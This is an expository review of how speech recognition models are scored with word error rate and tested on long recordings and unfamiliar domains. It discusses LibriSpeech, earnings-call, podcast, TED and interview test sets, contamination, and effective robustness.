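# Testing speech recognition on long recordings and unfamiliar domains

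## How speech recognition is scored, and what short test clips leave out

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text for uses such as dictation, video captions and meeting transcripts. Researchers compare ASR models on public test sets of audio with transcripts that people have written or checked. Most widely used sets contain clips a few seconds long, often of people reading aloud. Users may want to transcribe hour-long recordings with several speakers, specialist vocabulary and a poor telephone line. A model's score on short clips can be a bad guide to how well it will transcribe such recordings.

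### Word error rate

Scoring needs two texts. The reference is the human transcript that evaluators take as correct, and the hypothesis is the model's transcript of the same audio. A program lines the two up and counts three kinds of difference. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a reference word missing from the hypothesis, and an insertion is a word in the hypothesis with no counterpart in the reference. The word error rate (WER), in the form that *Learning from Distribution* (2026) and most other papers in the field use, is

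WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words in the reference.

Suppose an executive says the ten-word sentence "we expect our margins to improve in the second half", and the model transcribes it as "we expect our merchants to improve in second half now".

| Reference | we | expect | our | margins | to | improve | in | the | second | half | – |
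|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | we | expect | our | merchants | to | improve | in | – | second | half | now |
| Error | | | | S | | | | D | | | I |

There is one error of each kind, so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. Comparing the texts by position alone, fourth word against fourth word and so on, would find four errors, because the missing "the" shifts the words after it. Scoring programs avoid this by searching for the alignment with the fewest errors. Evaluators also usually remove capitals and punctuation from both texts first, so that formatting differences do not count. The formula gives every word the same weight, so "merchants", which ruins the sentence, and the lost "the", which hardly matters, each add ten percentage points to the WER.

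WER can exceed 100%, because N counts only the reference words and the number of insertions has no limit. If a speaker says "thank you" and the model writes "thank you for watching and see you next week", seven insertions over two reference words give a WER of 350%. WER can also exceed 100% over a whole test set. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's Whisper model and reported that its large-v2 version had a WER of 103.4% on Bengali and 128.4% on Mongolian. An empty transcript would have scored 100%, because every reference word would count as a deletion.

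### Cutting recordings into clips

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking that covered 86 systems by March 2026. The paper calls audio under 30 seconds short-form and anything longer long-form. It uses this cutoff because Whisper can process at most 30 seconds of audio at once, and many later models borrow Whisper's design.

Makers of short-form test sets generally cut them from long recordings. LibriSpeech, the best-known English example, is cut from audiobook readings. Vassil Panayotov, who prepared it, explained in its README file (2014) that the test audio breaks only at silences that coincide with sentence boundaries in the book. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) lists 2,620 clips and about five hours of speech for the easier of LibriSpeech's two test sets, which makes the average clip about seven seconds long.

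Cutting a recording into short test clips does part of the transcription work before the model receives any audio. In a full recording, the system has to find the speech among pauses, hold music and noise. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) describes errors that simpler tests typically do not show, including missed speech, which is scored as a run of deletions, and false alarms, where the system writes text although nobody spoke. A clip that begins and ends with a sentence gives the system little opportunity to make either error.

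Short clips also remove context. A model that transcribes one sentence at a time never has to keep a name consistent between the second minute and the fiftieth, and it cannot use the earlier mention to recognize the later one. *Beyond the Utterance* (2026) reports that accuracy drops near the start and end of each piece of cut audio, where the model has little speech on one side to use as context. Cutting mid-phrase, which a system may have to do when transcribing an hour of audio, probably does more harm than cutting between sentences.

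An error in one short test clip also can't affect the next, because the system transcribes each clip separately. On long recordings, some systems use their earlier output to help transcribe the next stretch of audio, and Radford and colleagues warn that a bad transcription of one stretch can make later ones worse.

Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, measured how much good boundaries can help. They recorded role-played calls between agents and customers, averaging about ten minutes, and ran the same models on the same audio cut in different ways. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 10.7% on segments that annotators had marked by hand and 42.9% when the audio was cut every 30 seconds regardless of content. IBM's Granite 2B went from 10.8% to 14.0%, while Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B barely changed, from 7.9% to 7.8%. Hand-cut clips therefore help some models much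 more than others, and a short-form score doesn't show which models rely on them.

Whisper's fourfold rise may be due more to long silences than to the length of the pieces. Each recording in this collection holds one side of a call, and the published totals imply that speech fills well under half of the audio. The 30-second blocks include the silence, which hand-cut segments leave out.

Cutting recordings into clips can also change which speech gets into the test. In *Updated Corpora and Benchmarks for Long-Form Speech Recognition*, Drexler Fox, Raj and colleagues (2023) examined VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches. Its makers had marked a segment as invalid when an existing recogniser got more than 20% of the characters wrong, and 57% of the transcribed segments were absent from the standard training and test portions. Drexler Fox and colleagues listened to several of the rejected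 segments and found that the audio was not markedly different from the rest. Such a filter tends to discard speech that is hard to recognise, including segments where the recogniser was at fault.

### LibriSpeech and the comparison with people

LibriSpeech contains approximately 1,000 hours of English from audiobooks that volunteers recorded for the LibriVox project, according to OpenSLR, which distributes it. About 960 hours are for training. The test audio is split into "test-clean" and the harder "test-other". According to *Quantizing Whisper-small* (2025), the makers ran an older recogniser on the speakers, ranked them by its error rate, and put those with lower error rates in the clean set. In the README, Panayotov called this method "very crude" and advised against relying on it completely.

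*Deep Speech 2* (2015) reported that Baidu's system had a WER of 5.33% on test-clean, compared with 5.83% for people. On test-other, people did slightly better, with 12.69% against the system's 13.25%. The Baidu team concluded that there was probably "little room for a generic speech system to further improve" on clean read speech.

For this comparison, two paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk transcribed each clip, typically about five seconds long, and the researchers kept the better transcript. In 2016, a reviewer for ICML, a machine learning conference, objected that the comparison seemed "biased and skewed", since human error on most clean speech is around 1%. If the reviewer was right, people can do better than 5.8%, and Deep Speech 2 beat a weak human baseline.

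The prediction was wrong in any case. By 2021 the best WER on test-clean was 1.4%, 73% lower than Baidu's result. Progress since then has been slight in absolute terms. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives 1.23% and 1.19% for two successive generations of one model family. Little room is left to measure further improvement. The Baidu team had estimated that errors in the existing reference transcripts rarely exceeded 1%, so some of the remaining "mistakes" may be places where the model is right and the reference is wrong.

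Models that score almost alike on easy speech can score very differently on other speech. In *Index-ASR Technical Report* (2026), five models score between 1.5% and 3.2% on test-clean and between 10.3% and 16.1% on GigaSpeech, which mixes audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos. The ranking also changes, with Step-Audio 2 mini falling from first on test-clean to third on GigaSpeech and Index-ASR, the report's own model, rising from third to first. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports a larger gap in dictation, where two commercial systems had WERs of 7.4% and 7.3% on quiet English, then 34.7% and 8.8% when the speakers whispered.

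Models that apparently beat people on LibriSpeech still did much worse than people on other recordings. Radford and colleagues suspect that the human score on LibriSpeech measured how well people cope with new material, while the machine score measured how well models cope with material like their training data. The workers who transcribed the clips had received little or no training on that collection, but the models had trained on hundreds of hours of it. No speaker appears in both the training and the test portions, so the models had not memorised the voices, but both portions had the same kind of volunteer reader, the same kind of book, and the same conventions for cutting and transcribing.

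A test set is in-distribution if its audio is the same kind that the model trained on, and out-of-distribution if it is a different kind. The same test set can be either, depending on the model. LibriSpeech, for example, is in-distribution for a model trained on its audiobooks and out-of-distribution for one that never used them. With recent models it can be impossible to tell which applies because, as Beck and colleagues point out, developers often do not fully disclose their training data.

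To support their explanation, Radford and colleagues compared two models that each had a WER of 2.7% on test-clean. One was a version of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier model from Facebook, trained on LibriSpeech. The other was Whisper large-v2, which had not used LibriSpeech's training portion. On Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences aloud on their own equipment, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 29.9% and Whisper 9.0%. The models also differ in design, so the comparison does not establish that familiarity explains the whole gap. It does show that test-clean scores cannot be used as a measure of general ability. The reviewer's complaint about the human baseline is compatible with this account, but it cannot explain why LibriSpeech-trained models made roughly twice as many errors as a person on other datasets.

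### Three kinds of model

ASR models differ in how each piece of text depends on the text before it, which affects how they handle long audio. All of them split the sound into short frames, which an encoder converts into numerical representations. Their output is made of tokens, which are letters, parts of words or whole words. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of converting the encoder's representations into tokens.

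A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) model labels each frame with a token or a blank, then merges repeated labels and drops the blanks, so that "CC-A-TT" becomes "CAT". It chooses each label without using the labels it has already output. This makes it fast, but it learns little about which words tend to follow which.

An encoder-decoder model also has a decoder, which writes the text one token at a time. Each token depends on the tokens already written and on the parts of the audio the decoder attends to at that step. The decoder therefore learns a good deal of ordinary language from its training transcripts. It must also determine when the text is finished.

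A transducer moves through the frames in order. At each step it emits either a token, which feeds into its later choices, or a blank, which moves it to the next frame. It stops when the frames run out. Drexler Fox and colleagues suggest that this may make it less sensitive to differences in length between training and test audio.

Many newer systems replace the decoder with a large language model already trained on large amounts of text, which also generates the transcript token by token. In March 2026, Srivastav and colleagues counted 32 open models with a conventional transformer decoder, as in Whisper, 26 with CTC, 12 with a large language model and 8 transducers, counting a few hybrids twice.

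Whisper is an encoder-decoder model with a fixed 30-second input, the same length as the pieces of audio OpenAI trained it on. For a longer recording, a separate program feeds it one 30-second window at a time and uses the timestamps the model predicts to decide where the next window begins. A seven-second clip fits in one window, so it doesn't test this process. About a third of the open models on the leaderboard derive from Whisper's encoder or architecture.

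### Unfamiliar speech and longer recordings

On the same leaderboard in March 2026, Cohere Labs Transcribe had the best short-form average, with a WER of 5.42%, but its average on the long-form sets was 9.73%. ElevenLabs Scribe v2 went from 5.83% to 7.32%. Length may not explain all of these increases, because the recordings also differ in content. The short-form average includes LibriSpeech, while the long-form sets consist of earnings calls, sociolinguistic interviews and TED talks. An earnings call has new speakers, company names and telephone sound as well as an hour of audio, and a single average does not separate the effects of these differences.

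Researchers can isolate the effect of length by testing a model on the same speech cut into segments of different lengths. Drexler Fox and colleagues did this with TED-LIUM, a set of TED talks, by joining its short segments into stretches of several minutes. On one portion of the talks, the word error rate of a transducer trained on short segments rose from 6.38% on the short segments to 7.02% on the joined ones. An encoder-decoder model also trained on short segments got much worse, mostly because of deletions.

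Researchers can isolate the effect of unfamiliar speech by keeping the clips short and changing their source. *Streaming Speech Recognition on a Microcontroller* (2026) tests two small models on short clips from LibriSpeech, Common Voice and FLEURS, all read or prompted speech without added noise. Both models made three to five times as many errors on Common Voice and FLEURS as on LibriSpeech.

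## What the test sets contain and how they were made

Most test sets of long recordings use audio published for another purpose, such as calls with investors, podcasts, television comedy and conference talks. Researchers select recordings and obtain reference transcripts for them. The sources differ in speakers, vocabulary, sound quality and length, and how well researchers can separate the effects of these differences depends on how the recordings were selected and transcribed.

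The table lists the main sets. The recording lengths for Earnings-21, Earnings-22, TED-LIUM and CORAAL come from *Investigating End-to-End ASR Architectures for Long Form Audio Transcription* (Koluguri, Kriman and colleagues, 2023). The total for Rev16 comes from *How Much Context Does My Attention-Based ASR System Need?* (2023). The durations for Meanwhile are estimates.

| Test set | Source | Recordings | Hours | Minutes per recording | Speakers | Reference transcript |
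|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings-21 | Earnings calls from 2020 | 44 | 39 | 18–96, average 54 | Executives, analysts, operators | Verbatim, with tagged entities |
| Earnings-22 | Earnings calls of companies in 27 countries | 125 | 119 | 15–123, average 58 | Same roles, more varied accents | Verbatim |
| Earnings25, full calls | Earnings calls from late 2025 | 514 | 498 | Average 58 | Same roles, mostly at US companies | Time-aligned, with speakers marked |
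| Earnings25, segments | US earnings calls from 2025 | 290 | 46 | 5–10, average 9.5 | Same roles, US companies only | Time-aligned, with speakers marked |
| Rev16 | Podcasts | 16 | 16 | Average 61 | Podcast speakers | From Rev's podcast benchmark |
| Meanwhile | *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert* | 64 | About 1 | About 1 | Mainly the host | Closed captions, corrected by hand |
| TED-LIUM 3, full talks | TED talks | 11 | 3 | 7–30, average 17 | One per talk | Segment transcripts, joined |
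| CORAAL | Sociolinguistic interviews | 231 | 136–159 | 1–82, average 35 | Usually two per interview | Includes disfluencies |

### Earnings calls

In an earnings call, executives of a listed company present its latest results by telephone or webcast, then take questions from financial analysts. An operator introduces the speakers with standard phrases, the executives largely read from a script, and the analysts speak more freely. One recording therefore contains prepared and spontaneous speech from people on different lines, and it includes many names and figures.

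In *Earnings-21*, Del Rio, Delworth and colleagues (2021) complained that the usual public test sets were over five years old, that many were not free, and that none covered a wide range of voices, technical subjects and acoustic conditions. Most of the team worked at Rev.com, which sells human and automatic transcription. They took their recordings from Seeking Alpha, a financial website that sorts companies into nine sectors, and randomly picked five earnings calls from 2020 in each sector. They dropped one call because it contained a lot of speech in other languages, and did not replace it. This left 44 calls (39 hours and 15 minutes of audio), with only four in the conglomerates sector.

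Each sector has five calls, which stops one sector from dominating the total but is too few to measure how hard a sector's vocabulary is. One recording in the industrial goods sector combines several strong accents with poor sound, and Del Rio and colleagues deliberately kept it as an example of real conditions. It is also one of only six calls with a sampling rate of 16,000 Hz, so it can make both that group and its sector look harder than they would without it.

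A sampling rate is the number of sound measurements per second in a digital recording. No recording can hold frequencies above half its sampling rate, so a file at 11,025 Hz lacks everything above about 5,500 Hz, including much of what distinguishes an "s" from an "f". Five Earnings-21 calls have that rate, 21 are at 24,000 Hz, and seven are at 44,100 Hz, the rate of a music CD. The rate is only a rough guide to quality, because a voice from a bad telephone line still sounds bad in a 44,100 Hz file. Apart from the rate and what they could hear, the makers had no information about how the calls were recorded.

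Del Rio and colleagues used Rev.com's own human transcription service for the reference transcripts. Experienced transcribers wrote the text and a separate group of senior transcribers reviewed it. The transcripts are verbatim, so they keep filler words, false starts and grammatical mistakes. If an executive says "we, uh, we grew reven- revenue", a verbatim transcript keeps all of it, while a non-verbatim one would have "we grew revenue". Del Rio and colleagues argue that a test should reflect the stumbles of real speech. However, a verbatim reference penalizes a model that has learned to tidy up speech, unless the scoring rules allow for it.

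Rev also tested two of its own models on Earnings-21, both trained on audio from its database. If the transcripts in that database follow the same house style as those in Earnings-21, the models had an advantage over their commercial rivals.

The most unusual feature of Earnings-21 is its entity labels, which mark names, organisations, dates, numbers and similar items in the reference transcripts. Rev's software first tagged items that people can write in more than one way, such as numbers, abbreviations and contractions. The open-source language tool spaCy then tagged people, organisations, nationalities and other categories, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. Evaluators can use the labels to calculate entity WER, for example on people's names alone, to check whether a model with a good overall score still gets names wrong. Each file is also labelled with its company, sector,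 financial quarter, sampling rate and number of speakers, and in some recordings the transcribers identified speakers by name.

A year later Rev published a larger set for studying accents. *Earnings-22* (Del Rio, Ha and colleagues, 2022) contains 125 calls, about 119 hours, from companies in 27 countries. The researchers aimed for five random calls per country, except for Ghana and Nigeria, where they searched specifically for calls to improve coverage of African accents and found four Ghanaian calls and one Nigerian. Rev's transcribers again produced verbatim text, a separate group checked it, and the researchers then removed notes about music, coughs and other noises.

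Del Rio and colleagues labelled each call with the country of the company's headquarters, because labelling every speaker's accent would have required language experts and a way of settling their disagreements. They cite earlier work on other earnings calls in which a manual check of a random sample seemed to support this shortcut. But the label may not match a speaker's accent, since a Japanese company may have an American finance director, and the analysts on its calls may work in London or New York.

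To compare accents, they grouped the countries into seven regions, partly by language family and partly by geography.

| Region in Earnings-22 | Countries | Calls | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish/Portuguese | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Portugal, Spain | 31 | 28.9 |
| Asian | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | 28 | 25.3 |
| English | Australia, Canada, South Africa, United Kingdom, United States | 26 | 22.9 |
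| Other Romance | France, Greece, Italy | 13 | 15.6 |
| Germanic | Denmark, Germany, Sweden | 12 | 13.5 |
| Slavic | Poland, Russia | 10 | 7.7 |
| African | Ghana, Nigeria | 5 | 5.1 |

Some of these groups are very mixed. The Asian region combines Indian executives, many of whom have used English throughout their education, with Japanese and Turkish ones. The African region is very small. The researchers name only two company websites as sources, those of MTN Ghana and Transcorp Nigeria, so the four Ghanaian calls may all come from one company. The error rate for a region this small may reflect a few speakers and telephone lines more than an accent.

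Earnings-21 and Earnings-22 are useful to compare because both contain earnings calls transcribed verbatim by the same company, and the average call in each lasts just under an hour. If a model does much worse on Earnings-22, accents are a plausible reason, since length and transcription style are unlikely to explain the gap. Foreign place names, company names and poorer connections may also contribute.

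*Earnings25* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a much larger collection from Bloomberg. Its full-call set has 498 hours of English-language calls from the last quarter of 2025 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large companies listed in the United States. The paper describes this as about 500 calls, but its tables by country and by industry both add up to 514, of which 482 are from companies based in the United States. The calls cannot be in the training data of any model finished before late 2025, which is an advantage over the older sets.

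The second part of Earnings25 has 290 segments, each five to ten minutes long and from a different industry. The industries range from 3D printers and adult nightclubs to wind turbines. The Bloomberg team grouped over 2,100 calls from US companies by industry and sampled equally from the groups. They used a CTC model to match each word of the transcript to its time in the audio, then joined consecutive stretches of speech into blocks without cutting through a speaker's turn. They discarded blocks that contained the operator's stock phrases or notes about non-speech sounds and picked one of the remaining blocks at random from each call.

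This design gives rare industries as much weight as common ones, and restricting the set to US companies reduces the variation in accent. The segments can therefore show how well a model transcribes a broad specialist vocabulary. With one segment per industry, though, they can't show that speech about wind turbines is harder to transcribe than speech about nightclubs, because any difference might be because of the speakers.

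The full calls and the segments also differ in more than length, so the gap between them can't be attributed to length alone. The segments come from a whole year rather than one quarter, they lack the operator's repetitive announcements, and they give unusual industries far more weight. Jiang and colleagues do not say who wrote the reference transcripts or whether they are verbatim, which makes their error rates hard to compare with those on Rev's sets.

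Their description of the older sets contains errors too. They put Earnings-22 at about 160 hours, but both the original paper and *Accents in Speech Recognition*, a journal article that presents the same corpus, give 119. The larger figure may be the total for both of Rev's sets, which is 158 hours. They also write that neither set has industry classifications or company identifiers, but the Earnings-21 metadata include each company's name and sector. Their claims that the older sets lack speaker roles and that Earnings-22 is not balanced by industry are better supported, since Rev chose the Earnings-22 calls by country.

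### Podcasts and television comedy

OpenAI assembled several other long-form sets in 2022 to evaluate Whisper. For podcasts, it started with 30 episodes from a public benchmark by Rev's speech recognition service. In some episodes, a significant part of the audio did not match the transcript, mostly where the hosts introduced sponsors. A system that transcribed one of these adverts perfectly would be marked wrong, because the reference transcript contained a different advert. OpenAI kept the 16 episodes without this problem, and this set became known as Rev16. Results on Rev16 are not comparable with results on all 30 episodes. The 16 episodes now also have a second set of transcripts.

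The 16 episodes in Rev16 average about an hour, like the earnings calls, but they contain conversation about general subjects instead of financial results. This makes Rev16 a better test of length for a model trained on a lot of conversational speech. *How Much Context Does My Attention-Based ASR System Need?* treats it as the in-distribution test set because its models had trained on 58,000 hours of Spotify podcasts. For a model trained on audiobooks, the episodes would be unfamiliar as well as long.

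The Meanwhile test set consists of 64 segments from *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*, an American comedy programme. It is named after a recurring feature in which Colbert jokes about odd news stories. He introduces the feature with long, elaborate comparisons full of rare words, brand names and cultural references. OpenAI started with each video's closed captions and corrected them by hand.

The 64 segments in Meanwhile last roughly a minute each. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "meanwhile"* lists their total size as 58 megabytes, which works out at an average of 57 seconds if the audio is in MP3 format at a common rate of 128 kilobits per second. A one-minute segment counts as long-form, but Whisper needs only two or three windows to transcribe it, compared with around 120 for an hour-long call, so an error has little opportunity to carry over from one window to the next. With one main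 speaker and studio sound, Meanwhile tests vocabulary much more than length. It also tests how well a model follows the host's fast delivery over audience laughter, but it provides no evidence about other voices.

A third set in OpenAI's evaluation, Kincaid46, has 46 recordings and transcripts from a 2018 blog article in which Jason Kincaid compared automatic transcription services. OpenAI used 25 of them to compare Whisper with human transcribers. Kincaid assembled the recordings to help people choose a service, so the set is better for comparing whole products than for finding out why one fails.

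### Talks and interviews

Among these sets, the TED talks come closest to testing length alone. Each has one speaker, a good microphone and a rehearsed text, and many models have trained on other talks from the same collection. However, the test portion has only 11 talks, and the longest lasts about half an hour, so it can't reveal problems that appear only after that point.

Even these 11 talks have more than one test version. TED-LIUM was made for short segments and leaves some speech, such as adverts, untranscribed. A system that transcribes a whole talk would be given insertion errors for correctly recognising that speech. OpenAI trimmed each talk from its first labelled segment to its last, which removes untranscribed material at the ends but not in the middle. *How Much Context Does My Attention-Based ASR System Need?* instead blanked out the untranscribed parts before running its models,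 and reports 2.6 hours of test audio, while the leaderboard by Srivastav and colleagues lists 3. Drexler Fox and colleagues released updated transcripts and alignments for long-form use. Small differences between published TED-LIUM scores may therefore come from how the data was prepared rather than from the models.

CORAAL, the Corpus of Regional African American Language, is a collection of interviews that linguists use to study how people speak. Its speakers vary widely in age, talk informally and often over each other, and use a dialect with its own pronunciation and grammar. The recordings last from under a minute to 82 minutes. Testing on CORAAL can show that a system works poorly for a group of speakers in natural conversation, but because the recordings differ from read audiobooks in several ways, identifying which feature causes the errors takes further analysis.

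Koluguri and colleagues used 231 CORAAL interviews averaging 35 minutes, or about 136 hours in total. Srivastav and colleagues report 159 hours, probably because they used a different release or selection. Koluguri's team removed pause marks and special characters from the transcripts before scoring, so two papers' CORAAL results may be based on different audio, different reference transcripts or both.

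### How researchers reuse the same recordings

Tests that name the same dataset may use different amounts of it, in different forms. The leaderboard uses all 119 hours of Earnings-22 in its long-form ranking and a five-hour subset, cut into short pieces, in its short-form ranking. The difference between a model's two scores doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the other 114 hours may be easier or harder than the subset.

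Rev made these sets for evaluation, but some researchers also train on them. *ReHear* (2026), which presents a method for learning from untranscribed speech, split both sets into training, validation and test portions. Its labelled test data consist of 4.9 hours from Earnings-21 and 12.4 hours from Earnings-22. A model trained this way is already familiar with earnings calls, so its results are not comparable with those of models that have never encountered them.

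Models can also be trained on earnings calls from other sources, such as SPGISpeech, a 2021 training collection with about 5,000 hours of them. Its transcripts leave out disfluencies, so a model trained on it may recognize the vocabulary of Earnings-21 well but still be penalized for omitting the fillers in Rev's verbatim references.

Srivastav and colleagues try to limit contamination by including at least one test set in each ranking whose licence forbids commercial use. In the long-form ranking, these are CORAAL and TED-LIUM. A company that respects the licences will not have trained a commercial product on these datasets, but its training data may still include some of the same recordings from other sources. TED talks, for example, are also available as online videos with subtitles.

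*Context-Aware Interleaved Batching for WhisperX* (2026) used Earnings-21 partly because its references are punctuated. The paper scored punctuation, which WER usually ignores, in the output of a Whisper-based transcription tool. The dataset's makers did not emphasise this use of the annotations.

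## How unfamiliar speakers, vocabulary and recording conditions raise the error rate

A model may do badly on earnings calls because it is weak in general, because anyone would find the calls hard to follow, or because the calls differ from its training data. WER alone doesn't distinguish these causes. Effective robustness, a measure speech researchers borrowed from image recognition, partly separates them. It measures how much better a model does on unfamiliar data than its score on a familiar benchmark predicts.

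### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models that identify objects in photographs, using both ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and unfamiliar images from other sources. Among the 78 models trained on ImageNet in the usual way, accuracy on the standard test images almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a newly collected version of the test, although every model did worse on the new images.

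A higher score on unfamiliar data may therefore reflect nothing more than higher accuracy in general. To remove that effect, Taori and colleagues defined the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the familiar test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the unfamiliar test, and β(x) is the unfamiliar accuracy expected of an ordinary model with familiar accuracy x. To find β, researchers fit a straight line through the scores of ordinary models after converting the scores to a logit scale:

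ln(β(x) / (1 − β(x))) = w · ln(x / (1 − x)) + b

The fit determines the constants w and b. The logit scale stretches the ends of the range, so a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is a much larger change on this scale than a rise from 50% to 51%.

In an example from the paper, model A has an accuracy of 80% on the familiar test and 75% on the unfamiliar one, and model B has 90% and 76%. If the line predicts 68% on the unfamiliar test for a model like A and 80% for a model like B, then A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −4 points. B is still slightly more accurate on the unfamiliar images, so it is the better choice for classifying them. Effective robustness is more useful for finding which training methods reduce the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data.

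In the image tests, only training on larger and more diverse data helped against several kinds of natural change. It typically helped by only one or two points, and not reliably. One model trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line.

With WER a lower score is better, so the subtraction runs the other way, from the expected error rate to the measured one.

### Equal scores on LibriSpeech, unequal scores elsewhere

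Radford and colleagues applied the measure to speech in 2022, with LibriSpeech as the familiar benchmark. Their clearest evidence is a comparison of wav2vec 2.0 Large and Whisper large-v2, which both had an error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's test-clean set. On 13 other test sets, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper averaged 12.8%. The table shows results for nine of those 13 sets.

| Test set | Kind of speech | wav2vec 2.0 Large, WER (%) | Whisper large-v2, WER (%) |
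|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | Audiobooks, easier readers | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| LibriSpeech test-other | Audiobooks, harder readers | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| WSJ | Newspaper text read aloud | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| TED-LIUM | Talks | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches | 17.9 | 7.3 |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| CORAAL | Interviews | 35.6 | 16.2 |
| AMI, headset microphones | Meetings | 37.0 | 16.9 |
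| AMI, distant microphone | Meetings | 67.6 | 36.4 |
| CHiME-6 | Conversations at home | 65.8 | 25.5 |
| Average of all 13 sets other than test-clean | | 29.3 | 12.8 |

Because the two models have the same score on test-clean, any line fitted to LibriSpeech scores predicts the same result for both. β therefore cancels out, and their effective robustness differs by 29.3 − 12.8 = 16.5 points. The audio consists of short clips, so length can't be the cause of this gap.

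The gap between the models was only one point on test-other, which contains the harder LibriSpeech readers, but roughly 4 to 40 points on audio from other collections. This suggests that the source of the audio matters more than how hard the readers are to recognize.

Whisper's WER also rose sharply, to 36.4% on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. Since Whisper had trained on very varied audio, much of wav2vec 2.0's 67.6% on the same meetings is probably due to the difficulty of the recordings. A model can have high effective robustness despite relatively low accuracy on LibriSpeech. The smallest Whisper model, with 39 million parameters, had a WER of 6.7% on LibriSpeech test-clean but roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other datasets.

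### Amount of data, variety of data and architecture

The matched comparison shows that the two models perform differently on unfamiliar speech, but it doesn't show why, because both their training data and their architectures differ. LibriSpeech contains 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks, whereas OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio covering many kinds of speakers and recordings. This version of wav2vec 2.0 is a CTC model without a separate language model, while Whisper's decoder can use patterns of English learned in training to predict a word when the sound is unclear.

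In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained the same 270-million-parameter CTC model separately on each of five public datasets, then on all five together, and tested each version on every dataset. The table gives the WERs without a language model, leaving out the version trained only on WSJ.

| Training data | Hours | WSJ | TED-LIUM | Common Voice | LibriSpeech test-clean | Switchboard |
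|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED-LIUM | 452 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 36.7 | 12.4 | 23.6 |
| Common Voice | 693 | 9.7 | 47.0 | 15.4 | 36.3 | 46.9 |
| LibriSpeech | 960 | 7.9 | 13.0 | 29.9 | 2.7 | 27.6 |
| Telephone conversations | 2,300 | 9.5 | 12.4 | 50.7 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| All five datasets | About 4,490 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 5.8 |

With the architecture fixed, the kind of training data still had a large effect on the error rate. The version trained on LibriSpeech had an error rate ten times as high on Switchboard as on test-clean, and the version trained on telephone speech had one seven times as high on Common Voice as on Switchboard. The number of training hours doesn't explain the pattern, since Common Voice provided more audio than TED-LIUM, but the version trained on it made almost three times as many errors on test-clean.

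A model trained on matching data can still make more errors than models trained on other data. The WSJ version was trained on only about 80 hours of audio and had a WER of 11.7% on the WSJ test set, higher than every version trained on other data.

The LibriSpeech version's error rates are close to those of wav2vec 2.0 in Radford's table: 29.9% for both on Common Voice, 27.6% and 28.3% on Switchboard, and 7.9% and 7.7% on WSJ. This suggests that these weaknesses come more from training on LibriSpeech than from anything peculiar to wav2vec 2.0, but it is not conclusive because the two teams prepared the text differently. Both are CTC models, so the comparison is little help in judging how much Whisper gains from its decoder.

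The combined version was trained on all five datasets, so its training data included every source in the table. A fairer test is CHiME-6, a set of conversations in people's homes that none of the versions had trained on. On CHiME-6, the LibriSpeech version had a WER of 79.6%, the telephone version 67.0% and the combined version 56.9%. Further training on audio with artificial noise and echo lowered the combined version's WER to 51.7%, close to the 51.3% of an official baseline system trained on CHiME-6 itself. The combined version's training data was both larger and more varied than the others', and Likhomanenko and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't easily separate the effects of size and variety.

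Radford and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the amount of training data. They trained medium-sized Whisper models on random portions of the full collection and measured their average WER on 12 English datasets.

| Training audio, hours | Average English WER (%) |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 |
| 6,811 | 19.6 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 |
| 27,243 | 12.3 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 |

The architecture was constant and the mixture of sources roughly constant, although a small sample misses some rare kinds of speech. The error rate fell substantially as training data increased to about 50,000 hours, but a further twelvefold increase lowered it by only one point. The amount of data therefore matters on its own. The telephone version in the 2020 experiment did not do well on Common Voice despite its 2,300 hours of training data, which suggests that variety matters too. Neither study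 trained one architecture on equal hours from a single source and from many, which would separate the two factors.

Using LibriSpeech as the benchmark for both models is also a problem, because it is familiar to wav2vec 2.0 but not to Whisper. Whisper's 2.7% therefore already includes a penalty for unfamiliar data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed how such a benchmark can be misleading by comparing image models trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Each group appeared more robust when the benchmark came from the other group's dataset, because its low score on that unfamiliar benchmark led to a low expectation for its scores on other data.

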